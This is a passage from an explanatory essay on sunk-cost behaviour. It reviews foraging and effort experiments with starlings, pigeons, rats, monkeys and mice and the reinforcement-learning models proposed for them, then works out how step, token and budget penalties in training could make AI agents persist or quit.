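One explanation is that the starlings expected the next trip to resemble the last, which means they were looking ahead but forecasting poorly. Another is that they were sensitive to sunk costs, so 60 flights made them more reluctant to leave than 5 did. A third is that flying had made them hungrier or given them time to empty their crops, the pouches where they store food.

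Cuthill and colleagues used six more starlings to test whether full crops had made birds in the first experiment leave early after short trips. Each reward now took five hops, and the feeder stopped after the fifth reward. To collect food as fast as possible, a bird should have taken all five rewards, however long its last trip was. The birds did so on more than 85 percent of visits, after both short and long trips. Full crops therefore did not explain the early departures in the first experiment. Hunger could still have made birds willing to do more hops for each reward after a long trip, although in the first experiment the time since a bird's last visit to the feeder did not affect how much it took.

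The second experiment also provides some evidence against sunk-cost sensitivity. The birds had no signal that the feeder had stopped, and they sometimes went on hopping for a sixth reward that never came. If a costly trip made them reluctant to leave, they should have done this more often after 60 flights, but they did it more often after 5. Cuthill and colleagues suggest that the birds had lost count of their rewards, and that they did so more often when losing count did them less harm. That explanation again assumes that a bird judges its next trip by its last.

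Relying on the last trip is a reasonable habit if the bird doesn't know how quickly conditions change. Cuthill and colleagues calculated that a bird that partly adjusts to its last trip collects a little less food in some environments than one that always goes by the average, but does better overall. Even in the berry example, where the last trip doesn't help predict the next, the habit reduces intake only slightly. A bird that stays 4 minutes after short trips and 8 after long ones collects 5.25 berries a minute, compared with 5.40 for a bird that always stays 6.3 minutes.

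Experiments with pigeons help separate the effects of forecasts from those of past costs. Bateson describes one that Kacelnik and Todd published in 1992, in which "travel" was a wait before the pigeon could start feeding again. The wait averaged 95 seconds in three conditions, but it had a single value in one condition, two values in another and ten in the other. The pigeons took the most food per visit when the wait was always the same and the least when it took two widely different values, although the marginal value theorem predicts that only the average matters. They also took more after a long wait than after a short one.

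Kacelnik and Todd explained the effect of variability by proposing that a pigeon bases each decision on a single remembered wait, drawn at random, instead of an average. In the berry example, a bird that was equally likely to recall a 4-minute trip or a 16-minute trip would stay 4 or 8 minutes. Its stays would average 6 minutes, compared with 6.3 if it used the average trip. This doesn't explain why the latest wait had a special influence, so in 1993 they added a rule that gives it extra weight.

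Their second experiment used two sets of waits with different averages, and both sets included waits of 1 and 13 seconds. After the same wait, pigeons took more food in the set with the longer average. Something other than the wait they had just finished must have caused the difference, most likely the waits they expected. This shows that expected waits matter, but it leaves open whether the last wait matters as well.

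In the most telling experiment, Shettleworth and Plowright (1992, *How pigeons estimate rates of prey encounter*) gave pigeons a series of simulated prey, some of which were poor because they brought food only after a long delay. At first the pigeons were more likely to accept poor prey after a long search. When the experimenters arranged for a short search to predict a long one next time, the pigeons became more likely to accept poor prey after a short search. If the time already spent searching had determined their choices, they would have accepted poor prey more readily after a long search in both cases. The pigeons may have given sunk costs some weight, but their expectations mattered more.

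Cuthill and colleagues suggest using lights to tell starlings how long future trips will be. If a light showed that the next trip would take 5 flights, and the birds still stayed longer after 60 flights than after 5, a wrong forecast of the next trip could not be the reason. The experimenter would still have to show that the extra flying had not made the food more valuable to them.

### Staying too long

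In most studies of patch foraging, people, monkeys and rodents stay longer than is optimal under the theorem, according to *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (Kane, Bornstein and colleagues, 2019). This over-persistence may have nothing to do with the journey.

In their own experiment, eight rats pressed a lever for sugar water, and each press at a patch brought less than the one before. Moving to a fresh patch took either 10 or 30 seconds. The rats correctly stayed longer when the move took 30 seconds, but on average they made about 3.4 presses too many. Garcia, Gupta and Wikenheiser (2023), in *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats*, had ten rats move between two arenas where food pellets arrived less and less often. The rats stayed 252 seconds on average, although leaving after 153 seconds would have earned them the most food.

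The evidence does not show that rats overstay more after longer journeys, though they should if a sunk-cost bias caused the overstaying. In Kane and colleagues' experiment, the number of extra presses did not differ significantly between the two travel times. In *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task*, which tested a large and genetically varied group, rats stayed too long when the delay between patches was short but left too early when it was long. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats left at about the right time or too early at the start of a session, then stayed longer and longer. Travel time was the same all session, so the last trip cannot explain the change.

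Kane and colleagues compared several other causes. Rats might dislike leaving food behind, or they might not value a large reward in a fresh patch in proportion to its size. Neither explanation predicts that the timing of a delay within each round matters. But when the experimenters moved 3 seconds of waiting from after the reward to before it, keeping the total at 15 seconds, the rats left about 2.3 presses earlier. This suggests that rats discount food they have to wait for. A model that gives separate weight to immediate and distant rewards fitted their behavior best.

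Eswaran and Neary's farmer abandoned a good field out of impatience, but impatience keeps a forager in a poor patch, because it can get a little food now by staying but more later by leaving. An impatient rat may get less food than it could, but its choice still depends only on future costs and rewards.

A bird that cannot judge time exactly should also aim to leave a little late, because leaving too early loses more food. In the berry example with 4-minute journeys, leaving two minutes early reduces a bird's intake from 9 berries a minute to 8, while leaving two minutes late reduces it only to 8.6. Bateson describes starlings that fed at patches where food arrived at regular intervals and then stopped without warning. Their pecking peaked when the next item was due, so they knew when to expect it, but they waited about one and a half times the interval before giving up. The extra wait took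 only a little time and kept them from missing an item of food by leaving too soon.

Fullness is unlikely to explain why Garcia and colleagues' rats overstayed, because the rats earned less food than they needed to maintain their weight, and they overstayed more in sessions where they earned less. They may also have been weighing the danger of moving or the chance to explore. Travel time in the previous day's session had a small effect on how long they stayed, which again suggests that they used past journeys to predict future ones.

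How long people stay may depend on what they believe is available elsewhere. Someone who thinks other patches are poor should leave later, because the present patch's yield takes longer to fall to the average they expect. *You are How You Eat* (Neville, Finnegan and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which people in worse moods persisted longer, and suggests this kind of pessimism as one possible reason. It also cites studies that found the opposite.

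### Rats on a circular track

Before the main Restaurant Row studies, Wikenheiser and Redish (2012), in *Sunk costs account for rats' decisions on an intertemporal foraging task*, argued that sunk costs explain why rats wait too long for food. Their rats ran around a circular track with three equally spaced feeders. Each feeder had its own delay, fixed for the session, and a rat could wait for the food or run on to the next feeder. In all six types of session, a rat would have earned food fastest by waiting only at the feeder with the shortest delay, but the rats nearly always accepted the short and medium delays, and often the longest too.

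Wikenheiser and Redish found that several other explanations, including settling for a good-enough strategy and discounting delayed food, failed to match this behavior. They then fitted a number, A, for each rat's reluctance to skip a feeder. They reasoned that running to a feeder is an investment, so a rat that has just made the run may be unwilling to leave with nothing.

The feeders were equally far apart, so the rats had always run the same distance. The experiment therefore could not show that they waited longer after investing more. The rats also had another run of the same length ahead of them. A rat that found running tiring would have a forward-looking reason to accept a long wait, since waiting postpones the next run.

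The model's reluctance term, A, was larger in sessions where the rat could have earned more by spending its time elsewhere. Wikenheiser and Redish took this to mean that the investment rats track includes how rich the environment is, as well as the energy they have used. A simpler possibility is that the rats did not adjust enough to each session. Suppose a rat always accepts a 20-second wait for one reward, and could earn two rewards elsewhere in that time in a poor session and four in a rich one. To fit these choices, A must be worth at least one reward in the poor session and three in the rich one, so it would rise even though the rat behaved identically in both.

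The fuller paper on this task, *Subjective costs drive overly patient foraging strategies in rats* (2013), is more cautious. It attributes the long waits to a cost of rejecting food, and describes the results only as consistent with a sunk-cost-like effect. A rat might be reluctant to reject food in front of it even if it had done very little to get there.

To support the stronger claim, an experimenter would have to vary the run the rat has just made while keeping everything ahead the same. For example, movable doors could send the rat to a feeder by a short or a long route, chosen at random, with every later run the same length. The rat would need enough practice to learn that a long route now does not mean a long route next. If it still accepted longer delays after the long route, the experimenter would then have to rule out hunger and fatigue, perhaps by making the long route slower instead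 of more tiring.

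## Does learning under effort costs produce history-dependent values?

Starlings, rats and pigeons learn what a reward is worth by working or waiting for it. Standard learning methods do not automatically assign more value to whatever took more effort, so learning under effort costs is not enough to explain history-dependent values, and we should not expect them in every agent that learns this way. Standard methods produce such values only after a change to the reward, the learning rule or what the agent can observe, and these changes have different effects.

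### Why standard methods ignore the past

Suppose an agent can reach a room by a steep path with an effort cost of 4 or a flat path with an effort cost of 1. Getting from the room to a reward of 10 has a further effort cost of 2. Temporal-difference learning moves each state's estimated value toward what follows it, so the room's value settles at 8. The effort cost of each path affects only the value at its start, which settles at 4 for the steep path and 7 for the flat one. Even if the agent treats the room as two different states, depending on which path it took, both settle at 8.

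La Camera and Richmond (2008), in *Modeling the Violation of Reward Maximization and Invariance in Reinforcement Schedules*, derive the same result for a series of identical trials with a reward at the end of the last one. For each trial of delay, they multiply the value of the reward by a discount factor, γ (gamma), which is less than 1. With n more trials to come after the present one,

value of the present trial = reward × γⁿ

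The learned values do not depend on the number of trials already completed. La Camera and Richmond also prove that the same is true of a common variant that spreads each correction over several earlier states, if it uses only the values of trials still to come.

Policy-gradient methods, a common way to train artificial agents, directly adjust the probability of each action, raising it when the total reward is high and lowering it when the total is low. Including costs the agent incurred before an action in that total does not, on average, change what the agent learns.

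Suppose an agent continues with probability 0.7 and quits with probability 0.3. The simplest version of the method multiplies the total reward by 0.3 if the agent continues and by −0.7 if it quits, then adds the result to the agent's tendency to continue. An earlier cost of 9 contributes −9 × 0.3 = −2.7 in the first case and −9 × −0.7 = 6.3 in the second. Its average contribution is

0.7 × (−2.7) + 0.3 × 6.3 = 0

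The same happens with any earlier cost and any probability, because the agent has paid the cost whichever action it takes. Individual updates can still be several units too high or too low, so engineers usually leave earlier rewards out of the total.

Neither result holds if the reward depends on the agent's history. The first result also requires the agent's state to include everything that helps predict the future.

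### Values learned in need

In *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, van Swieten and Bogacz made the reward depend on the animal's condition. They define need, m, as the difference between the ideal level of a resource and the animal's present level. A reward of size r then has a benefit of about m × r. If the animal has stored a value V for an option, it expects a benefit of m × V. It learns by these rules:

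prediction error = m × r − m × V

change in V = learning rate × m × prediction error

Need enters the learning rule twice, so it strongly affects how fast animals learn. In one simulation, van Swieten and Bogacz gave some animals a need of 2 and others a need of 0.2, and trained them 50 times with a reward of 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the high-need animals would correct 40 percent of the remaining error on each trial, and the low-need animals 0.4 percent. After 50 trials, their stored values would be 0.50 and 0.09.

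This difference would shrink with more training. The less needy animals would have reached 0.43 after 500 trials and would eventually approach 0.50 too. Under this rule, animals prefer the option they learned about when in need only because they learned about the alternative more slowly.

If an animal stored the benefit itself, the difference would be permanent, because the two values would settle at 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The earlier example of a starling that stores 10 for one key and 4 for another assumes this second kind of learning. Experimenters could distinguish the two kinds of learning by training birds for much longer and checking whether the preference fades.

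Van Swieten and Bogacz designed their rule partly to fit recordings of dopamine, a brain chemical whose release often resembles the prediction error in temporal-difference learning. Cone and colleagues had taught animals that a signal predicted salt. In animals that were short of sodium during both training and testing, the signal raised dopamine. In animals that were short of sodium only during testing, the salt itself raised dopamine, as it would in untrained animals. This suggests that these animals had learned little about the signal when they did not need salt.

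Effort can affect these values only by changing the animal's need, as a long flight may. A penalty that doesn't change the learner's condition would not affect the values.

### Reward measured against the moment before

Zentall's within-trial contrast changes the reward differently, by measuring it relative to the animal's state just before the reward arrives. Suppose a reward of 10 follows effort with a value of −4 in a hard job and −1 in an easy job. Each job has one cue before the work and another after it.

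| Cue and type of learning | Hard job | Easy job | Preferred cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work, standard learning | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Easy job |
| After the work, standard learning | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| After the work, reward coded by contrast | 10 − (−4) = 14 | 10 − (−1) = 11 | Hard job |

The same training can therefore lead to three different preferences, depending on which cues the experimenter tests and how the animal codes the reward.

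Temporal-difference learning does not produce this contrast, although it also works with differences. It compares the reward with the learned value of the state before it, and once an agent has learned that food comes next, the last moment of work has a value of nearly 10. Contrast occurs only if that moment counts as bad because it is unpleasant, even though it leads to food.

Complete contrast would have an odd consequence. Before the work, the hard job would be worth −4 + 14 and the easy job −1 + 11. Both equal 10, so the animal would not mind hard work, but real animals usually avoid it. We can allow for this by supposing that relief makes up for only a share, w, of the effort:

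cue before the work = 10 − (1 − w) × effort

cue after the work = 10 + w × effort

If w is one half, the cue before the work is worth 8 for the hard job and 9.5 for the easy one, and the cue after the work is worth 12 for the hard job and 10.5 for the easy one. This animal avoids the hard job but prefers the cue that follows it.

Such an animal could also show sunk-cost sensitivity. If it keeps track of its effort and has learned how good it feels to finish, then partway through a job

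value of continuing = 10 + w × effort spent − (1 − w) × effort remaining

When w is one half and 22 units of effort remain, the value is −1 for an animal that has spent nothing and 1 for an animal that has spent 4. The first should quit and the second should continue, even though both face the same remaining work for the same food. Here w has much the same effect as λ in Kleinberg and colleagues' rule.

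### Dopamine after hard work

In *The cost of obtaining rewards enhances the reward prediction error signal*, Tanaka, O'Doherty and Sakagami (2019) tested cues both before and after the work. Two monkeys had to hold their gaze on a target for at least 1.6 seconds in hard trials and 0.1 seconds in easy ones, though both kinds of trial took equally long. The monkeys failed more of the hard trials, so the experimenters cut short some easy ones to make rewards equally likely.

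Across 70 dopamine neurons, the cue for a hard trial caused a weaker response than the cue for an easy one. After the work, the cue for water caused a stronger response in hard trials than in easy ones. The example predicts this pattern when w is between 0 and 1.

The second effect was small. For a typical neuron, a randomly chosen response from a hard trial was larger than one from an easy trial about 53 percent of the time. One monkey preferred the water cue from the hard trials, but the other had no preference between the water cues.

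Tanaka and colleagues doubt that relief was the cause. In another task, the cues after the work did not predict whether water would come. The neurons responded to these cues equally after hard and easy trials, although the monkeys should have felt relief in this task too. Only the water caused a stronger response after hard work. Effort may therefore amplify a reward instead of adding a fixed amount of relief to it, but this test involved only 19 neurons.

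Studies with mice have found a larger effect of effort and a possible mechanism. Stanford University's *The neuroscience behind the sunk cost effect* (2026) describes an experiment by Eshel and colleagues in which mice received sugar water or direct stimulation of dopamine release. To get these rewards, the mice had to either poke their noses into a hole, up to nearly 50 times, or risk electric shocks. The mice released more dopamine at the reward when it was larger and when they had gone through more to get it.

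In *Cholinergic modulation of dopamine release drives effortful behavior*, Touponse and colleagues traced this increase to acetylcholine, another brain chemical. After hard work, nearby cells in the nucleus accumbens release acetylcholine just before the dopamine surge. The acetylcholine acts on the ends of the dopamine neurons, making them release more dopamine. According to SFARI's *Acetylcholine Helps Dopamine Reward Hard Work* (2026), disrupting this signal made mice less willing to work as the number of pokes rose, but they were still just as willing to collect easy rewards.

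In temporal-difference learning, a prediction error at the reward changes the value of what came before it, including the work. A larger dopamine signal after 50 pokes should therefore make a mouse more willing to make 50 pokes again, which is what the acetylcholine experiment found. This does not imply that a mouse halfway through is less willing to quit because of the pokes it has already made, so the evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Eshel's suggestion that dopamine could explain the sunk-cost effect.

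More dopamine also doesn't necessarily mean more enjoyment, although Stanford University describes the result as a greater rush of pleasure. *Neurochemical drivers of effort* reviews experiments in which rodents with impaired dopamine signaling became less willing to work for food but still preferred it. Dopamine may not always change stored values either. Neuroscience News' *Acetylcholine Decides Dopamine's Role* reports on a rat study by Jang and colleagues in which the timing of acetylcholine release helped determine whether dopamine promoted learning or more vigorous movement.

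Other recordings are easier to reconcile with contrast than with the standard theory. In *Dopamine dynamics in nucleus accumbens across reward-based learning*, dopamine in thirsty mice fell while they licked without reward and rose when the reward came, even if they could fully predict it. A standard prediction error should be close to zero for a fully predicted reward.

### Does faster learning change the final value?

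Tanaka and colleagues' monkeys were faster to learn which cues brought water after hard trials than after easy ones, but they ended up choosing equally well after both. This matches the simulation of need, in which learning speed affects a value only while the animal is still learning. If a reward is certain, fast and slow learners eventually reach the same value.

The final values can differ if rewards are uncertain and effort affects learning from wins and losses differently. In *Dopamine D2-receptor blockade in humans disrupts the effect of effort on learning*, Jarvis, Obawede and colleagues (2026) had people choose between two pictures by squeezing a grip. One picture required 44 percent of a person's maximum force and the other 5 percent. Each gave a reward with a probability of 0.7 or 0.3, and these probabilities changed without warning.

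Among 19 people who took a placebo, harder squeezes led to faster learning from wins and slower learning from losses. For 23 people who took sulpiride, a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor, the best-fitting model was one in which effort had no effect on learning. Jarvis and colleagues had planned to give everyone both treatments in separate sessions but analyzed only the first session because people changed their strategies in the second. This makes the comparison between the groups weaker than the original design would have allowed.

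Someone who learns faster from wins than from losses will overvalue an uncertain option however much experience they have. If an option pays 1 half the time and nothing otherwise, its average value settles at

speed of learning from wins / (speed of learning from wins + speed of learning from losses)

With equal speeds, this is the correct value of 0.5. With roughly the speeds that Jarvis and colleagues estimated, it would be about 0.53 for the picture that took a hard squeeze and 0.50 for the other. People in the placebo group also subtracted about 0.09 from the harder picture's value for the extra effort it still required, so they would usually choose the easier one. But if they could later have either picture without squeezing, they should slightly prefer the one that had taken more effort.

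### Value carried forward

La Camera and Richmond changed the learning rule instead of the reward to explain a pattern in how monkeys worked for water. In each trial, a monkey had to hold a bar while a red dot was on the screen and release it soon after the dot turned green. It received a drop of water after completing a series of up to three or four trials, and a cue showed how far through the series it was. After an error it repeated the same trial, so errors only delayed the water.

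The data came from 24 monkeys, which made more errors when more trials remained before they got water, as discounting predicts. But when the same number of trials remained, they made fewer errors if they had already completed more. In next-to-last trials, 20 of the 24 made fewer errors as the series got longer. For 12 of those 20, the difference between two-trial and three-trial series was significant.

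The monkeys could have made fewer errors in the early trials. When the cues were random, so a monkey could not tell how far away the water was, 10 of the 15 monkeys tested made errors at about the same rate throughout the series. That rate was close to their rate in the last trial of a series with accurate cues.

Standard learning gives every next-to-last trial the same value. La Camera and Richmond added a share, σ (sigma), of the previous trial's value:

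value of a trial = reward + γ × value of next trial + σ × value of previous trial

The first trial in a series has no previous trial, so it gets nothing from the last term. With a reward of 1, γ = 0.7 and σ = 0.2, the values in a two-trial series are

first = 0.7 × second

second = 1 + 0.2 × first

Putting the first equation into the second gives second = 1 + 0.14 × second. The second trial is therefore worth 1/0.86, or 1.16, and the first is worth 0.81. In a three-trial series,

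first = 0.7 × second

second = 0.7 × third + 0.2 × first

third = 1 + 0.2 × second

The values of the three trials are 0.68, 0.97 and 1.19. The next-to-last trial is worth 0.97, compared with 0.81 in the shorter series. Standard learning would give it a value of 0.70 in both. La Camera and Richmond convert values into error rates with an S-shaped curve. With a steepness of 3, a little below what they estimated for two of the monkeys, the error rate on that trial would be 8 percent in the shorter series and 5 percent in the longer one.

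One weakness of this comparison is that the next-to-last trial of a two-trial series is also its first, and a monkey that has just had a drink may be less attentive for reasons unrelated to the work it has done. Series of three and four trials avoid this, but only three monkeys did four-trial series, and two of them showed a significant difference. The model predicts a much smaller difference here, since the next-to-last trial of a four-trial series is worth 1.00.

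Selection complicates the Restaurant Row results, but it is a smaller concern here because a monkey could not skip a series. It might still contribute a little, since a monkey reached the second trial only by getting the first one right, and a motivated monkey was more likely to do so.

La Camera and Richmond compare the monkeys' behavior to the sunk-cost effect, but their rule carries value forward from one trial to the next, not cost. If the first trial of the three-trial series also cost 0.5, its value would fall and it would pass less value to the second trial, which would be worth 0.83 instead of 0.97. An agent that learned by this rule would persist more after completing more steps, but less if those steps had been costly.

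For the same reason, the rule cannot explain the starlings' preference. In the example with a reward of 10, a learner with σ = 0.2 and no discounting would value the cue after the hard job at 11.5 and the cue after the easy job at 12.25. It would prefer the cue that followed less work, whereas most starlings preferred the one that followed more.

### Effort as evidence

Past effort can be useful evidence for an agent that cannot observe everything relevant to its future, as it was for Navarro and Fantino's pigeons.

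Suppose each place a forager searches has a 50 percent chance of containing food worth 10 units of effort. If food is there, each search has a one in four chance of finding it, and each search takes one unit of effort. The first search is worth 0.5 × 0.25 × 10 = 1.25 units on average, so the forager should make it. Each failure makes it less likely that there is any food, which lowers the value of searching again. After one failure, the chance falls to 43 percent and another search is worth 1.07 units. After two, the chance is 36 percent and another search is worth only 0.90 units, so the forager should leave.

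Past effort can also make continuing the better choice when the food is certain to arrive, because less work remains. Watzek and Brosnan's monkeys, for example, had to track for only two more seconds once they had tracked for five.

If the agent's state includes the effort it has made so far, temporal-difference learning can use that effort as evidence about whether food is present or how much work remains. The resulting values depend on history, but the agent is still forward-looking. If a display showed either of these directly, the effect of past effort should disappear.

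### How general is the effect?

Effort costs alone are not enough to produce history-dependent values. Need and contrast produce them by making the reward depend on history, and standard learning can then store that reward like any other. How general the effect is therefore depends mainly on how often rewards depend on history.

The case for history-dependent values is strong when animals learn under different levels of need, because food does a hungry animal more good. A starling that has met one key only when hungry and the other only after eating has no experience of either key in the opposite state. Even if it could store a separate value for each key at each level of hunger, it would have to generalize to fill in the missing ones, and reusing the value it already has is a simple way to do so. This makes it less surprising that birds, fish and insects all prefer the option they learned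 about when hungry, and we should expect the same preference in other animals trained this way.

The evidence that effort produces history-dependent values is weaker when the effort does not change how much the animal needs the reward. The dopamine recordings show that the brain's response to a reward can depend on the work before it. But only one of Tanaka and colleagues' two monkeys clearly preferred the water cue that followed harder work, and other laboratories have not reliably reproduced this preference in pigeons.

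The case is weaker still for persistence. Of the changes to standard learning considered here, only contrast would make an agent less willing to quit because of its past effort when it can see how much effort remains. The acetylcholine experiments suggest a way to test this. Mice could be required to make a randomly chosen number of pokes, after which a tone would signal how many more they needed and they would be free to leave. If the dopamine boost after hard work causes sunk-cost sensitivity, mice that had made more pokes should be less likely to leave, and blocking acetylcholine's effect on dopamine should reduce that difference.

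## What agents trained under step and compute costs should do

Developers often penalize AI agents during training for the steps, tool calls or tokens (small pieces of text) they use. Standard learning methods do not make a goal more valuable because it took effort to reach, so such a penalty should not by itself make an agent sensitive to sunk costs. But some penalties give a forward-looking agent a reason to consider its past steps, and some training data can teach an agent never to quit. The predictions for each case assume that the agent has learned to maximize its training reward, which real agents may do only roughly.

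### A constant price per step

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for success and needs six more steps, each with a penalty of 1. If its chance of success is p, continuing is worth 10p − 6 on average. The agent should continue when p is above 0.6 if stopping earns nothing, or above 0.8 if stopping earns a reward of 2. The penalties for past steps are the same whether it continues or stops, so these thresholds should be the same after 2 steps as after 50.

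*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) derives a similar rule for how long a language model should reason. If each token carries a constant penalty, the model should stop when the accuracy it gains from one more token falls to the size of that penalty. The language model Inkling seems to have been trained in roughly this way. According to Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, its developers penalized each token and reduced the penalty when the prompt asked for more effort, although they have not published the formula. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trains its models' effort settings.

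### A price that changes during the run

Under other penalties, the same six steps can cost more or less depending on how many came before:

| Penalty on a run of n steps | Cost of six more steps at the start | Cost of six more steps after ten |
|---|---|---|
| n | 6 | 6 |
| n²/10 | 3.6 | 15.6 |
| 2 × (√(1 + n) − 1) | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| n, up to a cap of 12 | 6 | 2 |

If the total penalty for n steps is n²/10, taking six steps from the start adds 3.6, while taking six more after ten steps adds 15.6, raising the total from 10 to 25.6. An agent with an 80 percent chance of success and an expected reward of 8 for finishing should therefore continue at the start but quit after ten steps. This is the opposite of a sunk-cost bias, although the agent still considers only future penalties.

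The square-root penalty has the reverse effect. An agent with a 25 percent chance of success expects to earn 2.5, so it should quit at the start but continue after ten steps. An observer who didn't know about the penalty might think the agent continued because of the work it had already done.

Cursor, a company that makes coding software, uses a penalty of this kind. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula

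penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted total of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the curve. The square-root penalty in the table is the case where k is 1, q is one half and x counts only steps. Cursor chose a flattening curve because people notice extra effort more on easy tasks than on long ones. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding agent with a penalty based on the logarithm of length, which also flattens.

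A cap can make an agent's behavior look even more like a sunk-cost bias. In the table's last example, an agent with a 30 percent chance of success should quit at the start, when six more steps cost 6, but continue after ten steps, when six more cost 2. After twelve steps, six more cost nothing, so any chance of success makes continuing worthwhile.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a penalty that rises in proportion to the number of reasoning tokens until it reaches a cap. The penalty per token is lower when the prompt requests more effort, so a low-effort run reaches the cap after fewer tokens. This leads to the odd prediction that the model should start to treat extra reasoning as unpenalized sooner when the user has asked for less of it.

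However, the agent may never learn that steps past the cap carry no further penalty if few training runs reach the cap. An agent whose prospects were poor from the start should quit long before then, so one with poor prospects would get there only if they had looked better earlier.

### Fixed budgets

Under a hard budget, past steps matter because they reduce the number of steps left. An agent that has used 10 of its 14 steps cannot finish a job that needs six more. But an agent that has used 10 of 20 steps and one that has used 30 of 40 both have 10 left. If their tasks and prospects are the same and the cutoff is the only constraint, they should behave alike.

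Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, compared several ways of training agents to keep to a budget of steps, tokens or tool calls. They told the agent its total and remaining budget at every turn. One of their penalties starts when the agent exceeds its budget, rises steadily until the agent has used twice its budget, and then stays constant. With a budget of 20 steps, each step from the 21st to the 40th adds a penalty of one fortieth of the reward for success, and later steps add nothing. A forward-looking agent should become less willing to continue as it approaches the 20th step and more willing as it approaches the 40th.

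The developers of the language model Kimi K3 used a harsher penalty. Raschka reports that on simple tasks, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned 0, and any answer that exceeded the budget earned −1. Suppose an agent near its limit has a 30 percent chance of succeeding in time and a 50 percent chance of going over budget. Continuing is worth 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which is less than the 0 it would get for stopping with a wrong answer, so it should stop. Once it has gone over budget, it gets −1 whatever it does, so the reward gives it no reason to stop or continue.

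Developers can also combine penalties. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) describes a search agent whose reward weights accuracy at 0.5, tool use at 0.3 and length at 0.05. We expect that agent to be more careful about searches than about length.

### When failure has no price

Some penalties apply only to successful runs. *HMPO* (2026) rewards a correct answer within the budget and gives every other answer zero, so a long failure scores the same as a short one. If quitting also counts as failure, an agent trained this way should continue however poor its prospects are. This would be over-persistence without sunk-cost sensitivity, because the agent would be no more reluctant to quit after 50 steps than after 2.

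Details of the training algorithm can have a similar effect. Some algorithms divide a run's score by its length. A failure with a score of −1 counts as −0.01 per token over 100 tokens, but only −0.001 per token over 1,000, so training discourages each token of a long failure less than each token of a short one. Lamb and colleagues and Cursor both removed this division. Other developers leave runs that exceed the turn limit out of training, so the agent never learns that those runs failed. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) describes this exclusion as a way to encourage longer exploration.

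### Learning only from successes

Many developers train agents to copy successful runs. Suppose 100 runs hit the same setback. The agent quits in 50 of them and continues in the other 50, of which 5 succeed. If the developers keep only the successes, the agent continued in every run they keep. An agent trained to copy those runs will learn to continue every time, although continuing works only 10 percent of the time. If continuing takes six more steps, each with a penalty of 1, and success earns a reward of 10, continuing loses 5 on average.

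An agent trained only on successful runs cannot learn that a long run is often a bad sign, because every long run it has seen succeeded. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), failed runs were on average between 12.6 and 82.5 percent longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the set of tasks.

Copying successes does not always favor persistence. If the agent had started again in 50 of those runs instead of quitting, and 20 of those restarts had succeeded, the data would contain 20 restarts and 5 continuations. A model that copied these successes would restart 80 percent of the time. The bias is against giving up, which never counts as a success. It arises partly because the data do not account for the steps and compute each success used.

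*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows theoretically that some common methods of copying successful outcomes do not necessarily improve an agent. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) explains that related methods fail when outcomes depend on chance because an agent may copy a gamble that happened to succeed.

*AREX-2* (2026) keeps only runs with a high final score, but leaves in their setbacks to show the model how to recover. This may teach a valuable skill, but it provides no examples of tasks the agent should have abandoned. *StopLoss* (2026) describes a separate monitor that learns from both successful and failed runs and can stop the agent when failure looks likely.

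Some direct evidence suggests that training on longer runs increases persistence. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), an agent trained with a shorter limit on run length solved one task in 5 of 8 attempts, taking 13.0 rounds on average. An agent trained with twice that limit solved it in 3 of 8 and took 23.1 rounds. Eight attempts per agent are too few to show that the second agent was less successful, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing failures.

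None of this predicts that an agent will persist more after doing more work. That could happen if the training data included short runs in which the agent rightly gave up but included long runs only when they succeeded, because the data would then contain no examples of quitting late.

### What human text adds

Language models first learn by predicting text, much of which people wrote. If the people in those texts tend to finish what they have paid for, a model may do the same even if nobody trained it with step costs. If so, the effect should be larger in stories about money and pride than in plain records of tool calls, and an agent that learned only by trial and error, without human text, should not show it.

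But people have also written many explanations of why sunk costs should not matter. A model may recognize a textbook problem and give the textbook answer, so imitating human writing could either produce a sunk-cost effect or prevent one. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found no sunk-cost effect in one model on written scenarios that produce a large effect in people.

### What the four views predict

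Each of the four views of sunk-cost behavior in animals also suggests a prediction for a new AI agent. If natural selection removes the Concorde fallacy, enough training on reward should remove it too. Past steps should then affect the agent's choices only when they change the penalty for further steps, use up a budget or provide information.

Redish and colleagues argue that animals count the time they have spent since committing to an offer. If this is true of any agent that commits to a task, we should expect an AI agent to become less likely to quit as it takes more steps after accepting a task, even when it knows exactly what remains. Steps it took before accepting the task should have no effect.

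Under Kacelnik and colleagues' account, an agent might prefer one of two equally good tools because it learned about that tool when success was worth more. The account predicts that the steps taken in the current run have no effect.

If history-dependent rules are adaptations to particular environments, an agent's persistence should depend on the tasks it was trained on. An agent should persist more after many steps if long runs in training were usually close to success, and it may keep doing so in a test where that is no longer true. It should persist less after many steps if long runs were usually hopeless. Developers could test this by training two copies of the same agent, one on each kind of task.

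### How to test an agent

A fair test would keep the remaining task, the chance of success and the remaining budget the same, and vary only the steps already taken. For example, an agent might have to convert 5 or 25 files, with the number chosen at random, before repairing a program. Each file takes one step, and the files contain no information about the repair. The agent cannot quit until it has converted them all, which prevents attrition bias. It then learns that the repair will take six steps at a cost of 1 each, with an 80 percent chance of earning 10.

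Continuing is worth 2, so a forward-looking agent should stop if stopping pays more than 2. If the agent follows Kleinberg and colleagues' rule with λ = 0.1, it would stop only for more than 2.5 after 5 steps and more than 4.5 after 25. The experimenter could find the agent's threshold by varying the payoff for stopping until the agent is equally likely to stop or continue. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) uses a similar measure.

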